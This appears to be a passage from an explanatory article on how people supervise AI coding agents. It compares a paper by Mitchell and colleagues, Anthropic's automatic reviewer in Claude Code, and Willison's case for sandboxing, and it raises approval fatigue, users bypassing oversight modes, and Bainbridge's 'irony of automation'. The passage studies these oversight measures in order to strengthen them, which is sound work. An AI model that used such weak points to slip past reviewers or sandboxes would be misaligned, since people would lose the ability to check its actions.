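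Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI. The extra effort could do more harm than good if it drove users to bypass mode. The paper draws on research from aviation, medicine and human-computer interaction, but does not test its proposals on people supervising agents.

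Mitchell and colleagues respond to two objections: that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, and that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that explanations and logs help but cannot cure exhaustion, and that explanations can mislead. They also say that agents differ from search engines, which return results for the user to evaluate, because agents take actions that the user has to authorize as they happen.

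Anthropic compares the automatic reviewer with people as they behave now, while Mitchell and colleagues are interested in how well people could do with proper support. Willison would rather limit what the agent can reach. An employer could combine a sandbox with automatic review and keep trained people for the riskiest changes.

But automatic review could make those people worse at the job. Claude Code prompts the user after repeated blocks, when the agent is in difficulty and the user may not have looked at its work for hours. Mitchell and colleagues cite the "irony of automation", described by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983, in which operators become less prepared to take over as a system does more by itself.
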